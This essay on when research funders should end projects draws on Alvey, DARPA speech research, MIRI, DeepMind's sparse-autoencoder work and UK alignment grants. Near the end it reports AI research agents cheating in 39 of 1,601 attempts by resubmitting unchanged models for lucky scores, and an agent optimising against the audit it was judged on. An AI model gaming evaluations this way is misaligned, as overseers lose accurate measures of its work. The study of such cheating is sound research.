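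*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) describes plans for a follow-on project, which lasted two years and adapted the logic language to ordinary computers. The follow-on was probably justified, because the software already existed and a modest further payment would let many more people use it. If participants had expected this payment from the start, though, it could have contributed to a soft budget constraint by making them less careful in choosing hardware.

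### Britain's fixed term

The British government announced the Alvey Programme in April 1983. It had set up Alvey's committee at the industry's request, amid growing concern about foreign competition (Hansard, 1983). Companies, universities and government laboratories would work together on research still some way from the market, including knowledge-based systems, software engineering and computer chips. The funding was to last five years, until June 1988 (Keliher, 1987, *Policy-Making in Information Technology*).

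Strategic Computing could continue from one yearly budget to the next, but Alvey would end unless ministers approved something new. Members of Parliament were asking about a successor by October 1985. In Hansard (1985), the minister John Butcher replied that the people involved in the research were still forming a view on whether more was needed, and that he would consider this alongside proposals for European collaboration.

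Researchers know their work best, but asking them whether it needs more money has an obvious weakness, because they stand to receive it. The IT86 committee, which considered a successor to Britain's Alvey programme, recommended a much larger one. Stansell, in *U.K. Panel Seeks $1.5 Billion to Extend Alvey Computer Project*, reports that the committee wanted $800 million for research and $700 million for applications over five years. The total was about £1 billion at the exchange rate of the time, nearly three times Alvey's budget.

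Money for applications could have filled a real gap, because Alvey supported early research, which can succeed without helping a country's companies sell more computers. But that gap could justify either continuing or stopping. Supporters could say that Britain had paid for the research and now needed to apply it, while opponents could say that Alvey had produced no evidence that companies would use its results. The supporters' argument is sound only if the applications would have been worth more than their own cost.

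After the 1987 election, new ministers at the Department of Trade and Industry changed its research policy and declined to fund the IT86 plan at close to its proposed size. British teams could instead seek money from Esprit, the European Community's computing programme, and from a smaller national scheme. The government disliked favouring particular industries, so it had always been an unlikely sponsor for Alvey. Because Alvey had a fixed term, the government could end its support without cancelling the programme.

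Ministers decided whether the Alvey programme should have a successor before the main official assessments were available. The National Audit Office published its value-for-money examination, *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology*, in March 1988. The full official study, *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy, 1991), appeared three years after the programme's planned end. Its evaluators had worked while the research was under way, and *Real-time evaluation and the management of mission-oriented research* (Guy and Georghiou, 1989) presented early lessons, but even these came too late for the ministers' decision.

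Alvey is therefore best described as a programme that ended when its fixed term ran out. The end date protected the government from escalation, because anyone who wanted more money had to ask for a new programme. It gave much less protection against ending work that should have continued. The IT86 plan may have been too expensive, or ministers may have let useful work lapse because it no longer fitted their policy. An evaluation could have helped ministers tell which only if it had reported by about 1987, when many Alvey projects were unfinished.

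### A programme that met its targets and still ended

DARPA had made a similar choice about speech a decade earlier. In 1971 it began a five-year programme to build a computer system that understood continuous speech. Its targets were unusually precise for research. The system had to accept many speakers and a vocabulary of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, and get the meaning wrong in fewer than 10% of cases.

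Accounts differ on whether DARPA's speech research met its benchmarks. Roland and Shiman write that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, cut the research sharply because it had missed them. Other accounts say that Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon, met the benchmarks in 1976. DARPA nevertheless refused to fund a follow-on programme.

Even if Harpy succeeded, Heilmeier could have had good reason to stop. The targets allowed about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech, so a machine running a million instructions a second would have needed five minutes to process each second. Harpy also depended on a fixed network of permitted sentences and contained almost no information about language beyond it. It could meet the targets without bringing DARPA close to a system soldiers could use. Companies such as IBM and Xerox had also entered the field, so some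 of the research would continue without public money.

DARPA resumed funding speech recognition in 1984. By 1987, Carnegie Mellon had a system that recognised 1,000 words from any speaker with 95% accuracy, although it still needed about ten seconds to process each second of speech. Speech recognition became one of the clearest successes of Strategic Computing. The gap in funding may have delayed that success, which would make the refusal a wrongful termination. But the later researchers had much faster computers, and it is unclear how much another programme could have achieved without them in the late 1970s.

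## Does the absence of a market make alignment funders slower to stop?

British ministers let Alvey lapse before anyone knew what it had achieved, but they could expect to find out later from British companies' computer sales. A charity that funds alignment research may never find out whether its money helped. This seems to imply that it will keep paying for too long.

### What a funder sees instead of sales

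A commercial backer learns how a project is doing from outsiders with money at stake. Customers decide whether to buy the product, new investors decide whether to buy shares and at what price, and a larger company may buy the whole business. If none of them will pay, the company eventually goes bankrupt, and the project ends even if its backers still believe in it.

A charitable funder of alignment research has to rely on papers, other researchers' opinions, adoption by AI developers, and scores on standard tests (benchmarks). Each of these can make the research look better or worse than it is.

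| Signal | Why a poor agenda can look good | Why a good agenda can look poor |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Reviewers judge whether work is new and correct, not whether it will make future AI safer | Researchers may keep results private or need years of groundwork |
| Peer opinion | Experts may copy one another or share the same assumptions | The idea may be out of fashion |
| Adoption by developers | A method may simply improve today's products | The method may be meant for systems that don't exist yet |
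| Benchmark results | The benchmark may measure the wrong thing | Nobody may have built a benchmark for the problem |

Peer opinion is especially easy to overrate. Suppose five experts each judge agendas correctly 70% of the time, and all five call an agenda promising. If they judged it independently, a funder that initially thought the agenda had a 50% chance of being promising should be 99% sure. If four of them followed the first, the funder should be only 70% sure. Alignment research is a small field in which many experts know one another and apply to the same funders, so the lower figure may often be closer to how sure a funder should be.

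A funder can also be encouraged by activity it created itself. Open Philanthropy found that its interest in a cause, including its willingness to pay, strongly affected which opportunities it came across. It gave this as a reason to make some grants in order to learn, but the same effect means that a rush of good proposals may partly be a response to the money.

Developers have little reason now to adopt research meant for the distant future, so their lack of interest is weak evidence against it. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company said that outside teams can explore ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap". It also wanted to support research that would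 matter if today's main methods stopped working at larger scales.

The final outcome may not show whether an agenda worked either. Suppose an advanced AI system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and an agenda would lower this to 8% if it worked. A funder thinks there is a 50% chance that the agenda worked. If no catastrophe follows, that chance rises only to 50.5%. If a catastrophe does follow, the chance that the agenda failed still rises only from 50% to 56%.

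Funders can judge some alignment research much sooner. For example, researchers can use today's models to test whether a tool spots harmful requests. The lack of feedback is worst for research aimed at systems much more capable than any that researchers can test.

### Donors who cannot check what they paid for

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann used a similar problem to explain why nonprofits exist. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* illustrates his argument with a donor who pays for famine relief abroad and cannot see whether the food arrives. A company could deliver less than it promised and keep the difference. A nonprofit is not allowed to pay profits to the people who control it, so they have less to gain from cheating. Hansmann called it contract failure when buyers cannot tell whether they got what they paid for.

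*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that this explanation fits donors better than paying customers, and alignment funders are donors. But the protection may be weaker than Hansmann thought. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than companies.

Even if Hansmann is right, his solution addresses only dishonesty. A famine charity knows whether it delivered the food and might hide the answer. Alignment researchers often don't know whether their agenda will work, so an honest organisation can keep asking for money for a hopeless idea.

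Donors may also avoid checking what their money achieved. *Outcome-Oriented Philanthropy and the Problem of Institutional Design* (2018) describes an "iron circle" in which donors and nonprofits satisfy each other while disregarding the people they are supposed to help. It argues that the sector has no reliable way to direct money to the organisations that achieve the most, and blames the cost of information and the "specter of disappointment". A donor who is pleased to have helped has little reason to pay for an evaluation that might show the money was wasted.

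### Does weak feedback cause escalation?

Weak feedback makes a sensible funder slower to stop, so a funder can be slow without escalating. Suppose an agenda has a 30% chance of being good, and another year is worth funding as long as that chance is at least 15%. One funder receives yearly reports that are three times as likely to be negative if the agenda is bad as if it is good. After one negative report, the chance falls to 12.5%, and the funder should stop. Another funder's reports are only 1.2 times as likely to be negative if the agenda is bad. That funder should continue until the fifth negative report, when the chance falls to just under 15%.

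If the agenda is bad, the second funder wastes four more years of money than the first, even though it made the right decision each year on the evidence it had. Better information would have saved that money. Being more willing to stop would have saved it too, but would also have ended good agendas.

Weak feedback causes escalation only in combination with something else. Belief inertia could be one such factor, because an optimistic programme officer can more easily read an ambiguous report as good news. Career concerns could be another, because a programme officer can hide a failure that the funder's board cannot see for itself. Funders also face no equivalent of bankruptcy that would force them to end a project. A research nonprofit closes when its donors stop paying, so its survival mostly reflects what those donors have already decided.

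This argument is plausible, but the absence of a market cannot be the whole cause. Venture capitalists receive all the market signals listed above, yet Guler found that they became less likely to withdraw as expected returns fell. Guedj and Scharfstein also found that cash-rich drug companies kept developing weak drugs despite having trial results.

Markets also give investors reasons to escalate that a charity doesn't have. A foundation owns no shares that would become worthless if it stopped paying, and no co-investor can penalise it under a pay-to-play clause. It can often end its support by not renewing a grant.

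Clear feedback does seem to help, however, since the drug companies in Krieger's study responded when similar drugs failed. Overall, the evidence suggests that good information helps backers stop if they are willing to use it, but helps much less if they have a reason to continue.

### When weak feedback ends good work

A funder that expects quick results can instead stop projects too soon. Suppose it starts 100 projects, 30 of them good, and reviews them after six months. By then, 20% of the good projects and 10% of the bad ones have produced results. If the funder renews only those, it keeps 6 good projects and 7 bad ones, and drops 24 good ones. Of the projects it drops, 28% are good, which is close to the 30% it started with and well above the 15% needed to justify another year in the earlier example.

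Fashion can do similar damage. If funders cannot measure progress, they may pay more attention to what excites other funders and prominent researchers. Once funding shifts elsewhere, researchers leave and fewer papers appear, which makes the old agenda look as if it had no promising ideas left.

Short grants add to the risk, because good researchers may take other jobs while they wait for a decision. This particularly affects people who work alone on small grants from bodies such as the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports individuals as well as organisations.

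### What alignment funders have published

Coefficient Giving practises what it calls hits-based giving. Karnofsky (2016) set out the idea in *Hits-based giving*, when Coefficient Giving was still called Open Philanthropy, and said the organisation was open to funding work with more than a 90% chance of failing. It still expects some grants to have no impact and a few successes to account for a disproportionate share of the good it does.

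This is the heavy-tailed argument in a charitable setting, and here too it supports starting risky projects better than continuing unsuccessful ones.

The essay compares hits-based giving to certain kinds of for-profit investing. The comparison works well for choosing grants but less well for learning from them. A venture capitalist with 19 failures and one enormous success can count what the success earned. An alignment funder might fund a success without ever being able to identify it, and then the funder's record would look much the same whether it had chosen well or badly. Karnofsky recognised part of this danger, warning that being truly overconfident and underinformed would be extremely harmful to the organisation's work.

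The Alignment Project's grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the fund normally pays each month for work already done, once researchers have reported on their milestones. When a project ends, the fund's team checks whether it achieved all the agreed outcomes. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that if researchers cannot finish, the fund may stop paying or reclaim some of the money after a formal review. Extra money may be available, but applicants have to justify it.

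These rules make it easy to stop a project that fails to deliver what it promised. They are less useful for deciding whether an approach deserves more money, because a project can meet its targets, as DARPA's self-driving vehicle did, without showing that the approach works. For example, a team can complete every experiment it agreed to and find that the idea doesn't work.

The process for choosing projects is more independent than the process for monitoring them. A research sponsor helps each shortlisted applicant improve the proposal over about four weeks, and a panel that excludes the sponsors then assesses it. Afterwards, the sponsor typically speaks to the researchers every month. This should help the sponsor notice problems early, but someone who helped design a project may be reluctant to see it fail.

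The Alignment Project has a strong reason not to renew grants automatically. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round attracted more than 800 applications. The fund shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so an extension for a funded project has to compete with dozens of other serious proposals. *A* in the continuation rule is therefore probably high.

The greater danger may be that good projects end too soon. AISI recommends that projects it funds directly last four to six months and that others last 6 to 24 months. The Howard Hughes investigators began to outperform their peers only after four or five years. Projects that need more time may not have another competition to enter. In February 2026, AISI said a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and a similar programme was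 unlikely in 2026, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A project could therefore lose its chance of further support for reasons unrelated to its results.

The fund announced its first grants only in February 2026, so it has had little time to build a record of renewals. To judge whether any alignment funder escalates, a researcher would need to know what each grant had produced when the funder decided on renewal, whether the funder renewed it, and what became of the projects it dropped. Statements of philosophy and application rules don't contain this information. Without it, the claim that alignment funders are slow to stop is a prediction based on other fields.

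### MIRI gives up on its main programme

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley, California, cut back its main research programme even though no market signal had prompted it to. In 2017 it had begun looking for new foundations on which to build AI that would be easier to align than systems trained with today's usual methods. It kept most of this work private and described its published research as unrepresentative, so a funder who counted its papers would have learned little about the programme.

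In late 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. They thought progress was too slow given how soon human-level AI might arrive. Soares could not tell whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard, or MIRI had done the work badly.

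Because of the deadline, MIRI could stop without settling that question. If a solution is useful only before a certain date, slow progress lowers the chance of success even when the theory is sound. MIRI's leaders had no better plan ready and were pessimistic about most alternatives, but they still thought their time would be better spent looking for a new plan. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the old research.

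MIRI was not short of money. In 2020 it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy and $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), both philanthropic funders. The announcement that described the failure also reported a further $563,000 from SFF. This was not necessarily escalation, because the grant was for MIRI's research in general and MIRI was changing direction. SFF may have been backing the researchers, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does, rather than the programme they had given up on.

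Because the research was private, outsiders cannot check whether MIRI was right to stop. But the case shows that people can abandon their own agenda after more than three years while donors are still willing to fund them.

### Google DeepMind tests a favourite method

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which are hard for people to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite each list as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept, so that they could read what the model was representing. Google DeepMind's interpretability team once made scaling up and studying these autoencoders its two main goals.

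Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a model, so the team could not check the features directly. Researchers often measured how accurately an autoencoder reproduced the original numbers, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that improvements on this measure may not make the method more useful. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a different test, asking whether autoencoders could beat simpler methods at a task people already cared about.

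They chose to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, including ones disguised with tricks that the detector had not seen in training. The simpler method was a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples to separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's original numbers. The team expected a detector based on a few autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar tricks better, because it should depend only on the concepts that mattered.

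The result was the opposite. The linear probe was almost perfect even on unfamiliar requests. Detectors that used several autoencoder features did nearly as well on familiar requests but worse on unfamiliar ones. The team suspected that its autoencoders had seen too little real conversation, so it trained them further on chatbot replies. That helped, but the detectors still did worse than the probe.

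The autoencoders did help the team notice that only the harmless examples in its data included questions, so a detector could have scored well by looking for question marks. The team corrected this, which probably improved the linear probe too.

Smith and colleagues said that their own experiment was not enough to justify a change of direction. They also relied on other studies. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match several apparent successes of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues recalled that they had "really wanted SAEs to win" and had at first been misled by promising results, which disappeared when they found stronger methods to compare against. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects, so the two were not fully independent.

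The DeepMind team lowered the priority of basic research on autoencoders for now and speculated that the field had invested too much in them. It did not call them useless, and said it might return to this research if someone solved their main problems.

Other researchers disagreed about what the test had shown. Sam Marks, who also works on interpretability, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe at this task. Marks thought the results were evidence about the limits of interpretability in general more than about autoencoders. The team had also become less sure that an ideal autoencoder should win. But it replied that several attempts at useful tasks had failed, and that successes should have been easier to find if the technique were as good as people had hoped.

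Later evidence supports the team's caution. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial case with known true features and found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real models may represent concepts differently, so the figure does not directly apply to them.

In both cases, the researchers made the decision, not a funder. They also had other work to turn to, which may have made stopping easier. Outsiders can assess DeepMind's decision more easily because the team published a comparison of its method with a simple alternative. We can't tell from either case how often researchers give up an agenda when they should, since those who wrongly carry on have nothing to announce.

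## Which practices could alignment funders adopt?

MIRI's leaders and Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose to scale back work on ideas they had favoured. Funders cannot count on researchers to do this, so they need grant terms that work even when researchers want to continue. Companies, investors and science agencies have tried several such terms, but their experience is useful to alignment funders only where alignment research meets the conditions under which those terms were tried.

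| Practice | What it needs | Fit with alignment research | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged grants | Early tests that separate good projects from bad | Good for experiments with measurable targets, poor for theory | Money moves to ideas that are quick to test |
| Stopping conditions set in advance | Results that people can specify beforehand, and someone to enforce the conditions | Good for experiments, partial for theory | The funder excuses a narrow miss |
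| Reviewers who did not choose the grant | Independent forecasts | Possible, but many experts know one another | Reviewers share the funder's assumptions |
| An outside co-funder's willingness to pay | Funders who judge separately | Weak, because there are few large funders | Funders copy one another |
| Rewards for ending projects | Other work for the staff | Better in large laboratories than in small nonprofits | People start projects in order to end them |
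| Fixed terms | Evidence that arrives before the term ends, and a way to apply again | Good if the funder plans another round | Good work lapses |

### Experiments and theory

Staged grants and stopping conditions both rely on informative early results, which some alignment projects can supply. For example, according to UK AISI, one of the Alignment Project's first 60 grants supports Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who are developing a training method meant to make it easier to predict what kind of model will result. They plan to test it at a meaningful scale. Before such work starts, a funder could write down how accurate the predictions must be to justify funding a further stage.

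Another of the grants went to a team, including the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, that is using the theory of incentives and information to design rules for controlling advanced AI. A project like this might have no finished result after a year even if the approach is excellent, so the funder would learn little from a review then. A fixed term of several years would suit it better, with outsiders judging the whole body of work at the end, much as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does. The funder could still ask for interim work, such as a solution to the simplest version of the problem, but not receiving it would be weak grounds for ending the grant.

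A fixed term can also end good work if the funder plans it badly. Alvey's main evaluation came too late for ministers to use when they decided on a successor, and grantees of UK AISI's Alignment Project may have no second round to enter in 2026. To make a real decision at the end of a term, a funder has to schedule the evaluation and the next competition before the money runs out.

### Powers that funders already have

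British public funders can already stop a grant early. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which AISI belongs to, has published a model contract for the Alignment Project grants it pays for. Under this contract, DSIT reviews each grant monthly and can then continue it, change the amount, redefine the performance measures, require the team to improve, or end the funding. Failure to make satisfactory progress counts as a default, though DSIT must give the team a chance to fix any problem it considers fixable. Either side can also end the agreement without giving a reason, on 30 working days' notice.

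The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, has similar powers. ARIA's *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024) provides for quarterly reviews and 60 days' notice. AISI also makes smaller and staged awards. According to AISI's *Grants*, its Challenge Fund pays £50,000 to £200,000 per project, on the same monthly terms as the Alignment Project. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) covers how grantees could get money for a second phase.

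These powers let funders stop a grant, but don't make them likely to do so. Neither model contract specifies a result that would require the grant to end, and DSIT itself judges whether progress is satisfactory. Both funders can also redefine the measures partway through. This is sensible when a team discovers something better to work on, but it also allows a sponsor to rescue a favourite project by lowering the standard. An easy safeguard would be to have the team keep reporting against the original measures as well as the new ones.

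### Getting an independent judgement

Even a reviewer who did not choose the grant should estimate its prospects before reading the original forecast or talking to the programme officer. The funder can also look for reviewers beyond the people its staff already know. UK AISI received applications to the Alignment Project from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and successful applications came from fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. A statistician can judge whether an experiment supports the team's claims, even if they don't know whether the agenda matters for future AI systems.

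A funder could also renew a grant only if another funder will share the cost, as the US government now requires for its largest small-business research awards. This is harder in alignment research because funders differ so much in size. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The Alignment Project's coalition had raised £27 million in total when it announced its first grants. A small funder may follow a large one, or may be unable to afford a project it believes in.

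UK AISI says each member of the Alignment Project's coalition may score applications by its own criteria, which preserves some independence. At renewal, a funder could go further by asking other funders how much they would pay before telling them its own decision. An offer would be better evidence than a refusal, since a funder that refuses may just be short of money. But if another funder would pay the whole cost, the original funder should usually let it and spend its own money elsewhere. AISI applies similar reasoning when it asks Challenge Fund applicants for research that would not happen without its support.

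### Do cheaper experiments allow more small bets?

A funder can try more ideas on a small scale if each one costs less to test, and AI agents have begun to make some alignment experiments very cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked whether agents could find ways to correct ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' false beliefs), and complying with disguised harmful requests.

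For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each trial took about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

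An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960. The agents tested about 150 methods per fault for roughly that amount. Chen and colleagues also paid experienced researchers $150 an hour to develop ideas for seven of the faults, or up to $1,200 for an idea that took the full eight hours. These figures exclude the cost of processors and of preparing the benchmarks.

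The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the researchers. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. Chen and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, accept both points. But a funder placing small bets can now use agents as a cheap first test for these faults, even if they are no better than people.

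Cheap tests may also become possible on larger models. In an early trial, an agent spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, while the released version scored 72%. The agent had been optimising for the same audit, which makes its result less impressive. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also lists a study in which agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision.

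However, the 150 trials did not test 150 distinct approaches. Of the methods the agents proposed for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own corrected answers, and 95% of those for power seeking used one family of training methods. If either approach has a flaw that the benchmarks miss, nearly all the methods proposed for that problem will fail.

Cheap AI agents also raise the standard for some ordinary grants. If a team asks for $500,000 to improve a model's scores on public benchmarks, the funder could instead pay for a run of agents that costs a few thousand dollars.

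The greater worry is that funders will move money away from problems without a metric. Venture capital shifted in a similar way, towards ideas that could be tested quickly, after cloud computing made those tests cheaper. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a fault has no benchmark, and that some faults may appear only in tasks that take days. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise. Automated work on them could contain errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving everyone confident in a system that is not aligned.

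This is a reason to expect such a shift, but it doesn't show that the shift has happened. Cheaper experiments could have the opposite effect if a funder gets its measurable work done for less and spends the savings on work that is harder to measure. A funder could make this more likely by reserving part of its budget for problems without a metric and paying people to develop good tests for them. Chen and colleagues propose a division of work in which humans choose the benchmarks.

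### An invented renewal

In this invented example, a foundation awards an interpretability team $2 million over two years and releases half at the start. The team wants to build a tool that detects from a model's internal activity when the model is deceiving a user. The foundation would pay up to $6 million for a working tool and thinks the team has a 40% chance of producing one.

Before the first payment, the foundation records this forecast and agrees two tests with the team for month 12:

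- On kinds of deception it was not trained on, the tool must catch at least 10 percentage points more cases than a linear probe, with no more false alarms.
- It must keep that lead on a model at least four times larger.

If the tool passes both tests, the foundation pays the second million. If it fails both, the grant ends, even if it misses narrowly. If it passes only one, an outside reviewer estimates what another million would achieve, and a director who did not choose the grant decides whether to pay it. If the grant ends early, the foundation will pay the four researchers for three more months, which will cost 150,000 dollars. It will pay another 50,000 dollars when they publish their results, including what failed.

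At month 12, the tool beats the probe by 14 points on the small model but by only 3 on the larger one. The team believes more training data would fix this. The reviewer, who has seen the new results but not yet the original forecast, puts the chance of success at 20%, so the next million has an expected payoff of 1.2 million. The foundation's best unfunded proposal also costs 1 million. The reviewer gives it an 18% chance of a result worth 10 million, for an expected payoff of 1.8 million.

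| Millions of dollars | Best proposal still unfunded | Another funder has taken it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of continuing, after the 1 million cost | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Value of the best other use of the money | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| Transition pay and publication | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Value of stopping | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Decision | Stop | Continue |

The foundation should stop, even though the next million would probably do more good than it costs. Anyone who put the chance above about 27% would have continued, including a programme officer who still believed the original 40%. The decision therefore depends on the reviewer's forecast, but not much on the overall scale of the values, which nobody can check against a market. If the reviewer had overvalued both projects by the same proportion, stopping would still be right.

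The table includes the cost of publication but not its benefits. A clear account of why the tool's lead shrank on the larger model could save other teams from repeating the work, which makes stopping now and publishing a little more attractive.

Now suppose another funder has already agreed to pay for the rival proposal, and the foundation's next-best option would only break even. The foundation should now continue, even though the interpretability results and the reviewer's forecast are the same. This decision is less secure because it depends on the value the foundation placed on a working tool. If the tool were worth less than 4 million, the foundation should stop.

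### Objections to staged grants

Ending a grant may drive scarce researchers out of the field. Howard Hughes investigators received two more years of funding after losing their appointments, whereas an Alignment Project team could get six weeks' notice. DSIT does not cover the cost of ending people's employment. When ARIA ends a grant that is not in default, it pays costs the recipient cannot avoid and can cover normal redundancy costs for named staff hired for the project. These payments reduce the hardship but do not provide researchers with another alignment project to work on.

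Funders should include the loss of researchers in the continuation rule as a cost of stopping. In the first version of the invented example, stopping was better by 0.4 million, so the foundation should have continued if the field would otherwise have lost researchers worth more than that. But continuing a weak project is an expensive way to keep people. Transition pay for all four researchers came to 50,000 a month, so the second million could have supported them for 20 months while they worked on something better.

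Transition pay seems safer than a bonus for ending projects. Drug companies have not shown that such bonuses work, and a bonus does little for someone with no job to go to. A large laboratory can move its staff to another project, but a small nonprofit may need its funder's help. Funders could let researchers prepare their next proposal before the current grant ends, which DSIT already accepts as a legitimate use of research grants. They could also record where people go afterwards, to learn how many leave the field.

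Another objection is that grantees will choose easy milestones, which funders' selection criteria can encourage. The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, asks whether milestones are "ambitious yet well-defined and feasible enough", and applicants can most easily make milestones look feasible by making them less ambitious. A funder can reduce this problem by paying the team each month for running the agreed experiments, whatever they show, and using the results only to decide on the next stage.

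Funders could adopt two more safeguards that Chen and colleagues used against cheating by their agents. They required the agents to describe each method before seeing its results, and they kept one benchmark hidden from them. They still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. A research team can also repeat an experiment until it passes, so the funder could keep one test secret and run it only once. This works only for projects that produce something to test.

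Rapid AI progress may also make a grant's conditions obsolete. ARIA faced this problem in a programme that aims to develop AI systems with verifiable safety guarantees. *Safeguarded AI* describes a first phase in which up to five teams had 3.5 months to prepare full proposals for machine-learning research. ARIA then invited applications, by 1 October, for a single £18 million grant (ARIA, 2025), but cancelled the competition without awarding the grant.

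David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General AI systems had improved so quickly that he expected many of the capabilities the grant was meant to develop to arrive soon anyway. This lowers *V* in the continuation rule, because *V* counts only what a project adds to what would have happened without it. A condition about the team's own results would not have revealed the problem. A funder could add a condition about outside events, such as reviewing the grant early if a widely available model can already do what the team is trying to achieve.

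Dalrymple thought he would probably select none of the applicants, but it had not occurred to him that he could abandon the process so close to the deadline. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it, and the chief executive agreed. Someone from outside a programme can therefore help even when its director is not trying to defend it. ARIA's decision was also easier than most renewal decisions, because no team was yet relying on the £18 million.

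A funder could use AI progress as an excuse to drop any project it disliked or forgive any missed target. Outsiders could partly check ARIA's reason, because Dalrymple pointed to measurements by the nonprofit METR showing that several leading models in a row had exceeded expectations. ARIA also published a revised plan, which expands the programme's work on mathematical tools for checking AI and applies them to cybersecurity, whereas DARPA had quietly changed the goal of Strategic Computing. To show that the revised plan was the best use of the money, ARIA would still need to compare it with other proposals, as the foundation did in the example.
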